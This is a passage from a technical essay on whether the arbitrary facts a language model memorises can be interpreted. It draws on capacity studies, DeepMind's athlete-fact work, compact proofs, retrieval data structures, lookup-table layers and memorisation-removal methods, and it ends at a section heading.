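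Storage does not seem to have become more efficient, and this result matters more for the second premise. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and estimated how fast scores rose among models of the same size. The estimate was 0.13 percentage points per month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the true rate could be zero. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points per month at a fixed size. Developers have gotten better reasoning out of the same number of parameters, but apparently not more obscure facts. We would expect this if the facts have no shorter description, though developers may also have put little effort into teaching models facts such as the years museums opened.

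Li's results also agree with the experiment on experts. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted scores better than the number of parameters active per token ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41).

Li also uses the line in reverse to estimate the size of closed models from their scores, but these estimates are rough. The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in either direction, so for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, estimated at 4.7 trillion parameters, it runs from about 1.5 to 15 trillion. A model that declines to answer also looks smaller than it is, since a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer.

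The first version of the work was even less reliable. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that its code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li then revised the scoring and the questions. The finding of no progress over time held up in every check Sturb and LawrenceC ran, so it is much more reliable than the estimated size of any particular closed model.

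### What capacity leaves open

The measurements support the second premise, though the number of parameters needed per bit depends heavily on training. We cannot infer from them how a model arranges what it stores. At two bits per parameter, a biography of 47.6 bits takes up about 24 weights. A network could reserve 24 weights for each person or spread every person over millions of shared weights, with the same capacity either way. Someone building a network by hand could try to choose the more readable arrangement.

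A model can store an incompressible table in compressible weights. If it stores two bits of facts in each 8-bit weight, the other six bits could be redundant or follow a pattern that a researcher could describe.

When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer of a model close to its capacity, the share of knowledge lost could be much larger than that layer's share of the model. They mention this result but leave out the data. They compare the model to a safe with several combination locks, in that each fact depends on more than one layer. But removing a layer may also prevent the model from reading out facts stored elsewhere, so the experiment cannot establish that the facts themselves are spread across layers.

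## Why a memorised table offers no meaningful intermediate steps

Researchers explain a circuit by naming the quantities the network computes between input and output, such as the angles in modular addition. The third premise of the argument is that a network cannot have such quantities for an arbitrary table. Google DeepMind argued this in 2023, because no general rule connects a key to its value.

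### Two sets of coloured points

The team illustrates this with two sets of red and blue points on a plane. A learner sees a point's position and has to give its colour. In one set, both the positions and the colours are random. In the other, the points form nine clusters, coloured like a checkerboard.

A microfeature describes an input in highly specific terms, such as "is point number 582" or "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature describes an input in general terms and could help a learner to generalise if it is relevant to the task. For example, "lies in the top-left cluster" is a macrofeature, and a learner who recognises the cluster of a new point can give it the colour of its neighbours. Small networks that learn the checkerboard divide the plane in various ways, depending on their size and random starting values, and many of these divisions work. Both sets have microfeatures, since anyone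 can number the points, but in the random set the only general property that predicts a point's colour is the colour itself.

The terms come from an analogy with physics. The microstate of a gas is the position and velocity of every molecule, while its macrostate consists of a few measurable quantities such as pressure and temperature. Memorisation tasks resemble questions about a gas that you can answer only if you know its microstate.

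### From no rule to no circuit

Suppose a network has stored an arbitrary table of athletes and their sports. A relevant macrofeature would let a learner predict the sports of new athletes, which an arbitrary table doesn't allow, so the table has none. The network's intermediate states could therefore represent only two things.

The intermediate states could represent irrelevant macrofeatures. DeepMind found some in the language model it studied, where the residual stream carries "first name is George" through all the layers involved. Many athletes share this property, but it does not determine their sport. The states could instead represent mixtures of microfeatures, such as 3 × "is Michael Jordan" + 0.5 × "is George Brett", which can determine the sport but have no simpler description. A circuit needs intermediate quantities that both mean something and help produce the answer. DeepMind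 concludes that no circuit exists for such a table, unless we count writing out the whole table as one.

The team does not count "plays basketball" as a counterexample, although it is general and predicts the answer perfectly, because the network has this feature only after it has looked up the sport. An early layer could still produce a weak "plays basketball" signal that later layers strengthen. A researcher could read that signal, but it would only show how far the lookup had progressed.

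### Every neuron is a lookup table

We can describe any neuron exactly over a finite list of inputs by listing its activation on each one. Suppose a tiny network has three neurons, A, B and C, and scores each athlete by adding the activations of A and C and subtracting the activation of B. The network outputs basketball if the score is positive and baseball if it is negative.

| Athlete | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | A − B + C |
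|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Michael Jordan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Aaron Judge | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| George Brett | 2 | 5 | 2 | −1 |

A cut-off on the combined score separates the basketball players from the baseball players, but no cut-off on a single neuron does. Each column is a lookup table, and the output is a weighted sum of these tables. DeepMind describes training as solving a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding tables whose sum is high for the right answer and low for the wrong ones.

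This description is exact but much longer than the facts it explains. DeepMind studied about 50,000 neurons and 1,500 athletes, so the neurons' tables would contain 75 million numbers for 1,500 facts.

The same description fits networks that have a mechanism. The network that learned addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, so we could list each neuron's activation on all of them without mentioning a circle. DeepMind gives the example of a neuron in an image classifier that responds to vertical edges on the left of a picture. A list of its activations on every picture would be correct, but "vertical edge on the left" is more useful. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a lookup table can implement any finite function.

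Being able to interpret a network as a sum of tables is not evidence that it has memorised anything. If a network has memorised an arbitrary table, the only difference is that no better interpretation exists. DeepMind infers this from the definition of the task, not from the weights, so the inference depends on what counts as a better interpretation.

### Specific features can be meaningful

"Is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature, but it is easy to understand. In Beckmann's idealised account of how a model processes Jordan's name, an MLP layer detects this feature and then retrieves the facts associated with it. Beckmann calls this retrieval "feature recall". The feature only triggers the recall, and the facts come from the weights. If a model stores ten facts about each person, all ten lookups for a person can use the same feature.

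Every node in this account has a meaning, so the account meets DeepMind's description of a circuit. But it is no shorter than the table, because it needs a separate node for every person. The argument therefore rules out a circuit that summarises the table, but not one made of specific, meaningful parts. Whether trained networks contain such parts is an empirical question.

It is also hard to tell from the weights whether a layer recalls facts or detects patterns. Beckmann points out that we can read any matrix multiplication either way, as many inputs combining into one output or as one input retrieving many outputs. To separate the two, Beckmann proposes measuring how far each output feature $k$ depends on a single input feature:

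$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|},$$

where $w_{ik}$ is the weight from input feature $i$ to output feature $k$. A ratio near 1 suggests recall, and a ratio near 0 suggests combination. The measure has a problem with values that many keys share. If 500 basketball players each have a feature with the same weight on "plays basketball", the ratio is 1/500. The measure would classify this as combination, even though each of the 500 weights stores a separate fact.

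### Irrelevant features can still take part in recall

The argument also assumes that a network does not need macrofeatures that do not predict the answer. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested what networks do with such features by training small transformers on rule-based tasks in which 5% of the training answers had been replaced with random wrong ones. No rule produced the wrong answers, so the networks had to memorise them.

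One task was to add four-digit numbers. The networks first learned to add, and for a while gave the correct sums even for the examples labelled with wrong answers. Later they memorised the wrong answers but still computed the correct ones as an intermediate step. Du and colleagues tested this on the first digit of the answer by converting the residual stream directly into a prediction after each layer. At layer 2, the prediction matched the correct digit for about 50% of the mislabelled examples and the memorised digit for about 10%. By layer 3, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

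The other task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A network must first identify Adam's mentor to work out the answer, but it could skip this step when recalling a memorised wrong answer, since the mentor does not help to predict a random name. Yet when Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the residual stream, the networks became substantially worse at recalling the wrong answers, though less so than at answering questions they had to work out.

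The networks had apparently used the mentor as part of the key, so a feature can help to retrieve a value even if it is useless for guessing it. These networks computed the mentor because the other 95% of the examples required it. A network trained only on an arbitrary table would not need to compute it. Language models are more like Du and colleagues' networks, because they learn arbitrary facts alongside a great deal of text that follows rules. Researchers may therefore find meaningful features that help a model recall an arbitrary fact, but these features would not explain why the fact has the value it does.

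### Many weak votes

A network could also be well organised without having meaningful intermediate states. DeepMind suggests that a memorising network might resemble bagging, a method that trains many classifiers on random samples of the data and combines their answers. Each neuron would classify inputs slightly better than chance, and its mistakes would be unrelated to those of other neurons.

Suppose there are only two sports and each neuron votes for the right one 52% of the time. If the votes are independent, the majority of 1,001 neurons is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of 10,001 is right more than 99.99% of the time. Although no single vote means anything, the voting explains why the network is accurate, why removing one neuron hardly matters and how accuracy should grow with the number of neurons.

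DeepMind saw two difficulties with this approach. When an experiment rules out one hypothesis about the organisation, many similar ones remain, and they are often harder to test. The team also doubted that even a correct hypothesis would help much without meaningful intermediate states. How much it helps depends on the purpose. A voting model could help predict how a network responds to damage, but would not help a researcher find and inspect the fact about one person.

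### Measuring an explanation by its length

A more precise way to compare readings is to measure their length. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a pattern is real only if it has a description shorter than a list of the data. The total length is

$$L(D,H) = L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $H$ is the proposed pattern and $D$ the data. For modular addition, the second term is zero. With memorisation, the total grows with the number of examples.

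The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies mathematical explanations of neural networks, applies a similar idea to their behaviour. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) measures how surprising a behaviour is once we have an explanation for it:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

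The first term counts, in bits, the free choices in the explanation that happened to fit. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all coming up heads, or 256 bits. An observer may notice that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Specifying this takes 1 bit and lowers the total to about 107. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. Specifying the matching gates takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

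We can apply the same accounting to a network that has memorised the earlier table of a million random birthplaces. Without an explanation, its correct answers carry 7.64 million bits of surprise. Listing half the table takes 3.82 million bits and leaves 3.82 million bits of surprise, while listing all of it takes 7.64 million and leaves none, so the total stays the same. ARC concludes that a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has lower total surprise. It also suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Training had to get a million answers right, each out of 200 possibilities, which is also 7.64 million bits of optimisation, so we have no reason to expect a better explanation.

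*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an essay by a researcher at ARC, discusses sophistication, a measure on which a random table is simple because only structure counts. A random string has almost the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity, but "it's random" describes everything important about it. An object's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set containing it, provided that the information needed to pick the object out of the set looks random. For the birthplaces, a very short program can specify the set of all tables that assign one of the 200 cities to each person. The remaining 7.64 million bits pick out the actual table from that set, and they have no structure that a researcher could have missed. However, this describes only the table, and the network's method of looking up its entries could still have structure.

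### Proving that a network works

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) offers a standard that does test the method. It uses an explanation to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation makes the proof short, measured by the computation needed to check it, and keeps the guaranteed accuracy close to the true accuracy.

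Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The researchers had learned that the single attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it. Using part of this explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 34 million operations. A proof that used more of the explanation took about 2 million operations but guaranteed an accuracy of only 70.2%.

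The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation leaves out small effects that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for these effects combining in the worst possible way. In one attempt, this made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small. A network that stores many overlapping facts could have the same problem, since each fact might interfere slightly with the recall of others. ARC avoids the worst-case assumption by treating unexplained parts as unrelated until someone finds a connection. This gives more realistic estimates but no guarantee.

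A compact proof cannot simply write out a memorised table, because it must also show that the weights produce that table. Gross made the same point about the largest-number task in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. "It computes the maximum" is a very short description of what the network does, but it does not explain how. A compact proof compresses the work of running the network on every input, not the network itself.

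For this reason, a random table does not rule out a compact proof. The number of steps needed to run a network on every input is roughly the number of parameters times the number of inputs. Gross's target for a good explanation is roughly their sum, which is the number of steps needed to read everything once. At two bits per parameter, a million birthplaces need about 3.8 million parameters. The full check then takes roughly 3.8 trillion steps, and the target is 4.8 million, nearly 800,000 times fewer. We cannot check the table without reading its million entries, but their randomness doesn't require a full run of the network for each. If the network kept each person's city in a few separate weights, a proof could check that person by reading only those weights. If every answer depended on all the weights, we would need some other shortcut.

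Gross told Filan that proofs can be compact only because networks "don't treat every input specially". A memorising network must return unrelated values for different people, but it can retrieve them all in the same way. So the third premise establishes that the table's contents have no shorter description, but not whether the retrieval process has one.

Researchers have not yet shown how well such proofs work for memorised facts. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes useful proofs for modular addition and more general group operations, but these tasks have rules. Gross also found the nonlinear parts of networks the hardest to compress, which is discouraging for facts in MLP layers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to score the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by any method. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*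 (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes restructuring a network into simpler parts without changing its function. This could make the lookup easier to follow, but it could not make a random table shorter.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

Researchers can also explain an answer by the training that produced it. The essay on ARC's research points out that a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. To reproduce a network that memorised a table, we would also need the table. The 3.8 million parameters in the example take up 61 million bits at 16 bits each, while the names and birthplaces take up about 19 million bits if the names come from a billion possible ones. If training is fully repeatable, the table, the training program and the seed therefore describe the weights in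 far fewer bits than the weights take up. But we would have to repeat the training to use this description, and it would not show how the finished network finds an answer.

For a single answer, DeepMind suggests using influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if one example had been missing from its training data. The basic formula is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

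where $z$ is the training example, $z'$ the answer to explain and $L$ the model's loss. The gradients $\nabla L$ describe how the loss changes with each weight, and $H$ corrects for the curvature of the loss. An example gets a high score if learning from it changes the weights in a way that also makes the answer more likely. DeepMind notes that this may be uninteresting for a model trained only to reproduce a table, because we already know which entry produced each answer. Language models learn facts from ordinary text, so the source is less obvious.

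In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied a method of this kind to a model with 8 billion parameters and its 160 billion tokens of training text. To test whether a passage influenced an answer, they trained the finished model on that passage for one more step and measured how much the answer's probability rose. Their method found more influential passages than a conventional search based on matching words, but the word search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many influential passages did not state the fact but made the answer more likely in other ways, for example by reinforcing common names or typical answers to that type of question.

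In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that contained a given fact. This let them check that the model had learned the fact from those sentences before testing whether influence functions could find them. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact. Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks, so some of the mismatch may come from the method.

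Text that doesn't state a truly arbitrary fact can only help a model guess it from base rates, so the passages that do state it should influence the model's answer most. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had trained on more text. We would expect this if such models recall more facts and guess fewer.

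## Whether incompressible facts must be stored in a scattered form

The argument's fourth premise, that efficient storage scatters each fact over many shared weights, conflates three separate properties. A table can have incompressible contents, distributed storage, or an access procedure (the steps that lead from a key to its value) that nobody understands. A printed phone book has incompressible contents, but every number has its own line and anyone can explain how to find it. The network that adds modulo 113 spreads its work over many neurons, yet researchers understand it, and a short rule generates its whole table.

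Computer scientists have long studied how to store arbitrary tables in little space. In what they call the retrieval problem, a data structure must return the right value for every key in the table but may return anything for other keys. We know exactly how the solutions work and how much space they use, so we can check whether the three properties have to occur together.

### Giving every fact its own place

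An array is enough to store the table of a million birthplaces if the people are numbered from 1 to 1,000,000 and each of the 200 cities has an 8-bit code. Slot 582 holds the code for person 582's city. The array takes 8 million bits, slightly more than the minimum of 7.64 million, because 8 bits can distinguish 256 cities and the table has only 200.

Names are not consecutive numbers, so a program needs a way to find the row for each name. A hash table does this by applying a hash function to the name, which gives a row number. Two names can get the same row number, so a conventional table stores each name next to its city to tell them apart. With a billion possible names, this adds about 11.4 million bits, for a total of at least 19.4 million. Storing the names also lets the table recognise when a name is missing.

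A minimal perfect hash function avoids most of this extra storage. It is chosen for one particular set of keys and maps a million names to a million different slots, so the structure no longer has to store the names. *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008) describes this as the traditional solution to the retrieval problem. The function takes about $\log_2 e \approx 1.44$ bits per key, so the function and the array together take about 9.4 million bits.

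A neural network can also store each fact separately, with one neuron that responds to one person and adds that person's city to the residual stream. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that roughly one neuron per pair of subject and relation is enough, and contrasts this with storing facts in embeddings. This arrangement is easy to read but can use far more weights than necessary. If the residual stream has 1,000 entries, each neuron has 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights, so a million people need 2 billion weights. A trained model that stores two bits per parameter needs 3.8 million. Even if each neuron returned a whole invented biography of 47.6 bits, it would use 2,000 weights where a trained model uses about 24.

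The waste comes from the width of the residual stream, though, not from storing the facts separately. In Ravfogel and colleagues' construction, the width grows only logarithmically with the number of subjects and relations, so the number of weights stays roughly proportional to the size of the table in bits, as in the most efficient storage.

### A table in which no slot holds a fact

Other retrieval structures are fully distributed. They rely on XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree, so that 10 ⊕ 11 = 01. In *The Bloomier Filter* (2004), Chazelle, Kilian and colleagues use hash functions to assign each key a few slots in a shared array. In the simplest version, the value is the XOR of whatever those slots contain:

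$$h(x) = \bigoplus_{j \in A_x} a_j,$$

where $A_x$ is the set of slots assigned to key $x$ and $a_j$ is the content of slot $j$. Suppose there are three names, A, B and C, and four slots that contain 10, 11, 00 and 01.

| Name | Slots | Computation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 10 ⊕ 11 ⊕ 00 | 01 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 11 ⊕ 00 ⊕ 01 | 10 |
| C | 1, 3, 4 | 10 ⊕ 00 ⊕ 01 | 11 |

No slot here holds a fact. A's value, 01, appears in slot 4, the only slot not used to look up A. The same is true of B's value in slot 1 and C's in slot 2.

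Editing a single fact is also awkward. Suppose C's value has to change to 00 while slot 4 stays the same. The slots must then contain 10, 00, 11 and 01, so slots 2 and 3 both change, even though C does not use slot 2. A and B each use both of the changed slots. If slot 4 may change too, there are other solutions, but slot 3 changes in all of them because, with these assignments, it always equals the XOR of all three values.

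The structure can store any values if the slot assignments are suitable. Each name gives one equation, and we can write the equations as a matrix with a row for each name, a column for each slot and a 1 wherever the name uses the slot. If no row is the XOR of other rows, the equations have a solution for every choice of values. Chazelle and colleagues find a solution by repeatedly looking for a slot that only one of the remaining names uses and setting that name aside, then filling in the values in reverse order. This would fail for A, B and C, because every slot has at least two users. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh solve the equations directly, which works whenever the rows are independent. For large tables where each name uses three slots, this lowers the number of slots needed from about 1.23 to 1.12 per name. When each name uses six, the structure needs only 1.004 slots per name.

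| Structure | Where one city is | Bits for a million birthplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Array with numbered people | one slot | 8.0 million |
| Hash table with names | one row | at least 19.4 million |
| Perfect hash function and array | one slot | 9.4 million |
| XOR, three slots per name | no single slot | 9.0 million |
| XOR, six slots per name | no single slot | 8.03 million |

(The figures for XOR leave out the hash functions, which take up little space.)

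An XOR structure can therefore store an incompressible table in distributed form and still be read by a one-line procedure. A complete explanation of it is that procedure plus a long table. Scatter alone does not make the structure opaque, even to someone who has never seen the design. If we flip bits in slot 4, the same bits flip in the answers for B and C, and the answer for A stays the same. We could repeat this for every slot to work out which slots each name uses and how they combine.

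A trained network is much harder to analyze than an XOR structure. A fact may depend on millions of weights instead of three slots, the weights combine through nonlinear functions, and nobody designed the retrieval procedure. Some networks may still use a simple procedure. Associative memory matrices, for example, store all their facts in the same weights but retrieve each one with a single multiplication. DeepMind also considered whether a language model's early layers hash athletes' names. The XOR structures prove only that a short procedure can retrieve facts from distributed storage, so researchers have to look for such a procedure in each network.

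### The price of separate slots

Giving each fact its own slot takes a modest amount of extra storage, so efficiency does not force facts to be distributed. A perfect hash function needs 1.44 extra bits per fact, however long the fact is. This adds 18% to the storage for an 8-bit city and 3% to the storage for a 47.6-bit biography.

Theory suggests that some extra storage is unavoidable. Hu, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2025), in *Static Retrieval Revisited*, cite an earlier proof that a retrieval structure whose values can change after construction needs at least a constant number of extra bits per fact. *Fingerprint Filters Are Optimal* (2025) calls perfect hashing the classic way to allow such changes, and notes that nobody has found the exact minimum number of extra bits.

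Hu and colleagues also prove that distributed storage has less of an advantage than researchers had expected. If a table never changes and the length of each value grows with the logarithm of the number of keys, any structure with constant-time lookups needs extra bits in proportion to the number of facts. A perfect hash function with an array is therefore already optimal, up to a constant factor in the extra bits. A structure can avoid this overhead if lookups may take longer, or if it shares its space with another large data structure.

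Distributed and separate storage can also be combined. Chazelle and colleagues describe a version of their structure with two tables. The first uses XOR to store which of a name's slots belongs to that name alone, and the second holds the value in that slot. Changing a value then affects only one slot, and the total space remains proportional to the size of the table of facts.

### Lookup tables inside language models

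Some recent language models contain explicit lookup tables. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such design, Engram, from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. The paper argues that ordinary transformers waste their early layers assembling familiar names and phrases. In one earlier analysis, a model needed six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person.

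At each position in the text, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters. It applies eight hash functions to each of these sequences, or n-grams, and so retrieves 16 rows from 16 tables. Joined together, these rows form a vector $e_t$. Training adjusts the contents of the rows like any other weights. The same n-gram always retrieves the same rows, whatever the text is about, so a gate determines how much of the result to use:

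$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_t)^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here $h_t$ is the residual stream, which already contains information from earlier in the text, and $d$ is its width. The function $\sigma$ keeps the gate between 0 and 1. Engram multiplies $W_V e_t$ by this gate, applies a small correction based on neighbouring positions, and adds the result to the residual stream.

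Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same text with the same amount of computation per token. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 72 experts per layer to choose from. The other had 55 and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for tables. The tables raised the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 50.9 to 55.9, but on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things, only from 19.2 to 19.4. We would expect this if storage capacity depends mainly on the number of parameters, since both models have the same number. A larger version with 18.5 billion parameters of tables scored 21.2 on PopQA.

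When the team switched off the tables in the finished model, the model kept 29 to 44% of its scores on factual benchmarks and 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the text contains the answer. This test does not establish Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the tables are the model's main store of facts. As they acknowledge, the rest of the model had never operated without the tables, so switching them off may disrupt it in other ways. The tables also help to identify names, and a model that no longer recognises Diana will fail a question about her even if the answer is stored somewhere else.

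Adding a table does not guarantee that a model will use it. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on two models called Logos and Praxis, describes a similar memory, which has 1.8 billion parameters in the larger model. Training almost closed the memory's gates, to an average of at most 0.0141, and removing the memory made almost no difference. The report points out that the layers before the memory already combined neighbouring tokens, so the tables may have had little to add.

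DeepSeek has since put Engram into a released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has these tables in two of its layers, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026). A researcher can compute from the text alone which rows such a model will retrieve, though nobody can do this for the facts in an MLP layer. But the rows do not correspond to facts, because many n-grams share each row. *TF-Engram* (2026) notes that this kind of compression changes what an entry means.

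Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, show how much this matters by changing facts through the tables of another model, LongCat-Flash-Lite. The rows depend on the wording, so "of Alex" and "does Alex" retrieve different ones. The team therefore has the model generate several phrasings of each question and finds one change to the retrieved vector that produces the new answer for all of them. It then solves for the changes to all the affected n-grams at once:

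$$\min_U \;\|AU - B\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2.$$

The matrix $A$ has the same form as the one for XOR retrieval, with a row for each phrasing, a column for each n-gram and a 1 wherever the phrasing contains the n-gram. $B$ holds the desired changes to the retrieved vectors, and row $u_j$ of $U$ is the change to the vector for n-gram $j$. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is higher for short or common n-grams because they also appear in unrelated text.

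After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of phrasings not used in the edits. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. When the team trained only the rows that the original prompt retrieved at the end of the name, the edits worked for 99.0% of original prompts but only 59.1% of new phrasings. Editing a fact therefore requires changes to several shared rows, but a researcher can list those rows in advance. These results show that the rows can override an answer, but not that the tables contained the original fact.

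### Confining memorised text to chosen neurons

Developers could also keep the MLP layers but change how training uses them. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first studied ordinary training. They trained small transformers on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second experiment, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated material and switched those neurons off.

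Both methods damaged the model's general predictions less when removing random tokens than when removing ordinary stories. One of them was very effective at removing the random tokens but much less effective on the stories. We would expect the opposite if incompressible content were especially hard to isolate. The stories were probably harder to separate because they share vocabulary and grammar with everything else the model had learned. Real facts fall in between, because a fact such as a birthplace may be arbitrary but usually appears in an ordinary sentence.

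Ghosal and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent memorises an example using the features that serve general prediction, even when a separate set of features could hold it. They first tried to prevent this by letting repeated stories update only certain neurons and all other text update only the rest. This made the model's predictions on new text worse. Switching off the memorising neurons worsened the predictions further, because training had adapted the other neurons to work with them.

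The method that worked makes 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer available to all text and sets aside the other 30% as "sinks". Each document has an identifier that activates the same selection of sinks every time the document appears. Between repetitions of a document, training on other text partly erases it from the shared neurons. The sinks are active less often, so less is erased from them and memorised text builds up there. After training, the developers switch off all the sinks.

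In the experiment with stories, this left the model predicting new text about as well as one trained in the ordinary way. Its loss on the repeated stories, which ordinary training had brought close to zero, rose to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. Ghosal and colleagues also tested models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of web text and stories, and the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorised and new stories. The method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but much less well at 50%.

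The sinks separate memorised text from general ability without giving each document its own place, since there are far fewer sinks than documents. The team tested only word-for-word memorisation. A person's birthplace may appear in hundreds of documents with different identifiers, so confining facts to sinks would require labels for the facts themselves.

### Separating memorising weights after training

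In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found that even after ordinary training, the weights used for memorisation are partly separable from the rest. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A single memorised passage tends to have high curvature, because small changes to the weights spoil its exact wording. But each passage depends on different directions. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 in a direction that affects only that passage, and a curvature of 1 in a direction that affects them all. The average curvature is then 0.1 in each private direction and 1 in the shared one. Directions with low average curvature are therefore more likely to be used for memorisation.

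To find these directions, the team ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each MLP matrix $W$, they collected the vectors that entered it and the gradients at its output, and computed the main directions of each, $v_j$ and $u_i$. This lets them write the matrix as a sum of components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j.$$

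The estimated curvature of each component is $\lambda_i\mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ measure how strongly the gradients and inputs vary along the two directions. Merullo and colleagues kept just enough of the highest-curvature components to make up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the MLP matrices in each of three layers, out of 32.

Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could recite 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on other abilities varied:

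| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |

Recall of rare facts fell most. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on the most common types of fact hardly changed. This is roughly what we would expect if rare facts depend on specialised weights. But arithmetic, which follows rules, declined more than factual recall overall. In one example, the edited model set out a word problem correctly and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues accept that the deleted components may include precise, sophisticated structure as well as memorised items. They also expect that further training could restore some of the deleted text.

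The method separates weights by how widely the model uses them and cannot pick out the weights for one fact. It can separate the memorising weights as a group, but they remain scattered among the individual parameters because each component spans a whole matrix.

"Irreducibly distributed" is therefore a poor description of arbitrary facts, since a data structure can keep them in separate slots with a small overhead. It may describe how ordinary training stores them, because the usual loss rewards correct predictions, not separate storage. Researchers have not found a way to separate every fact in an ordinary model, but they have not proved that none exists, so even here "irreducibly" is stronger than the evidence supports.

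## What DeepMind found when it tried to reverse-engineer athlete lookups

The argument that large tables of arbitrary facts may have no compressible mechanism grew out of an attempt to find one. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, December 2023), a series of five posts, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a language model gets from an athlete's name to their sport. The team traced the lookup to five MLP layers but could not explain what happens inside them, and more or less gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person.

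The team studied facts because it expected the model to store them in superposition. More facts are always useful to a model, so training favors packing them tightly. Facts about different people also rarely interfere with each other, since the model never has to recall two athletes' sports at the same token. Athletes were a good choice because many people share each first name and surname, so the model usually has to combine the parts of a name to identify the person.

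### From a whole model to five layers

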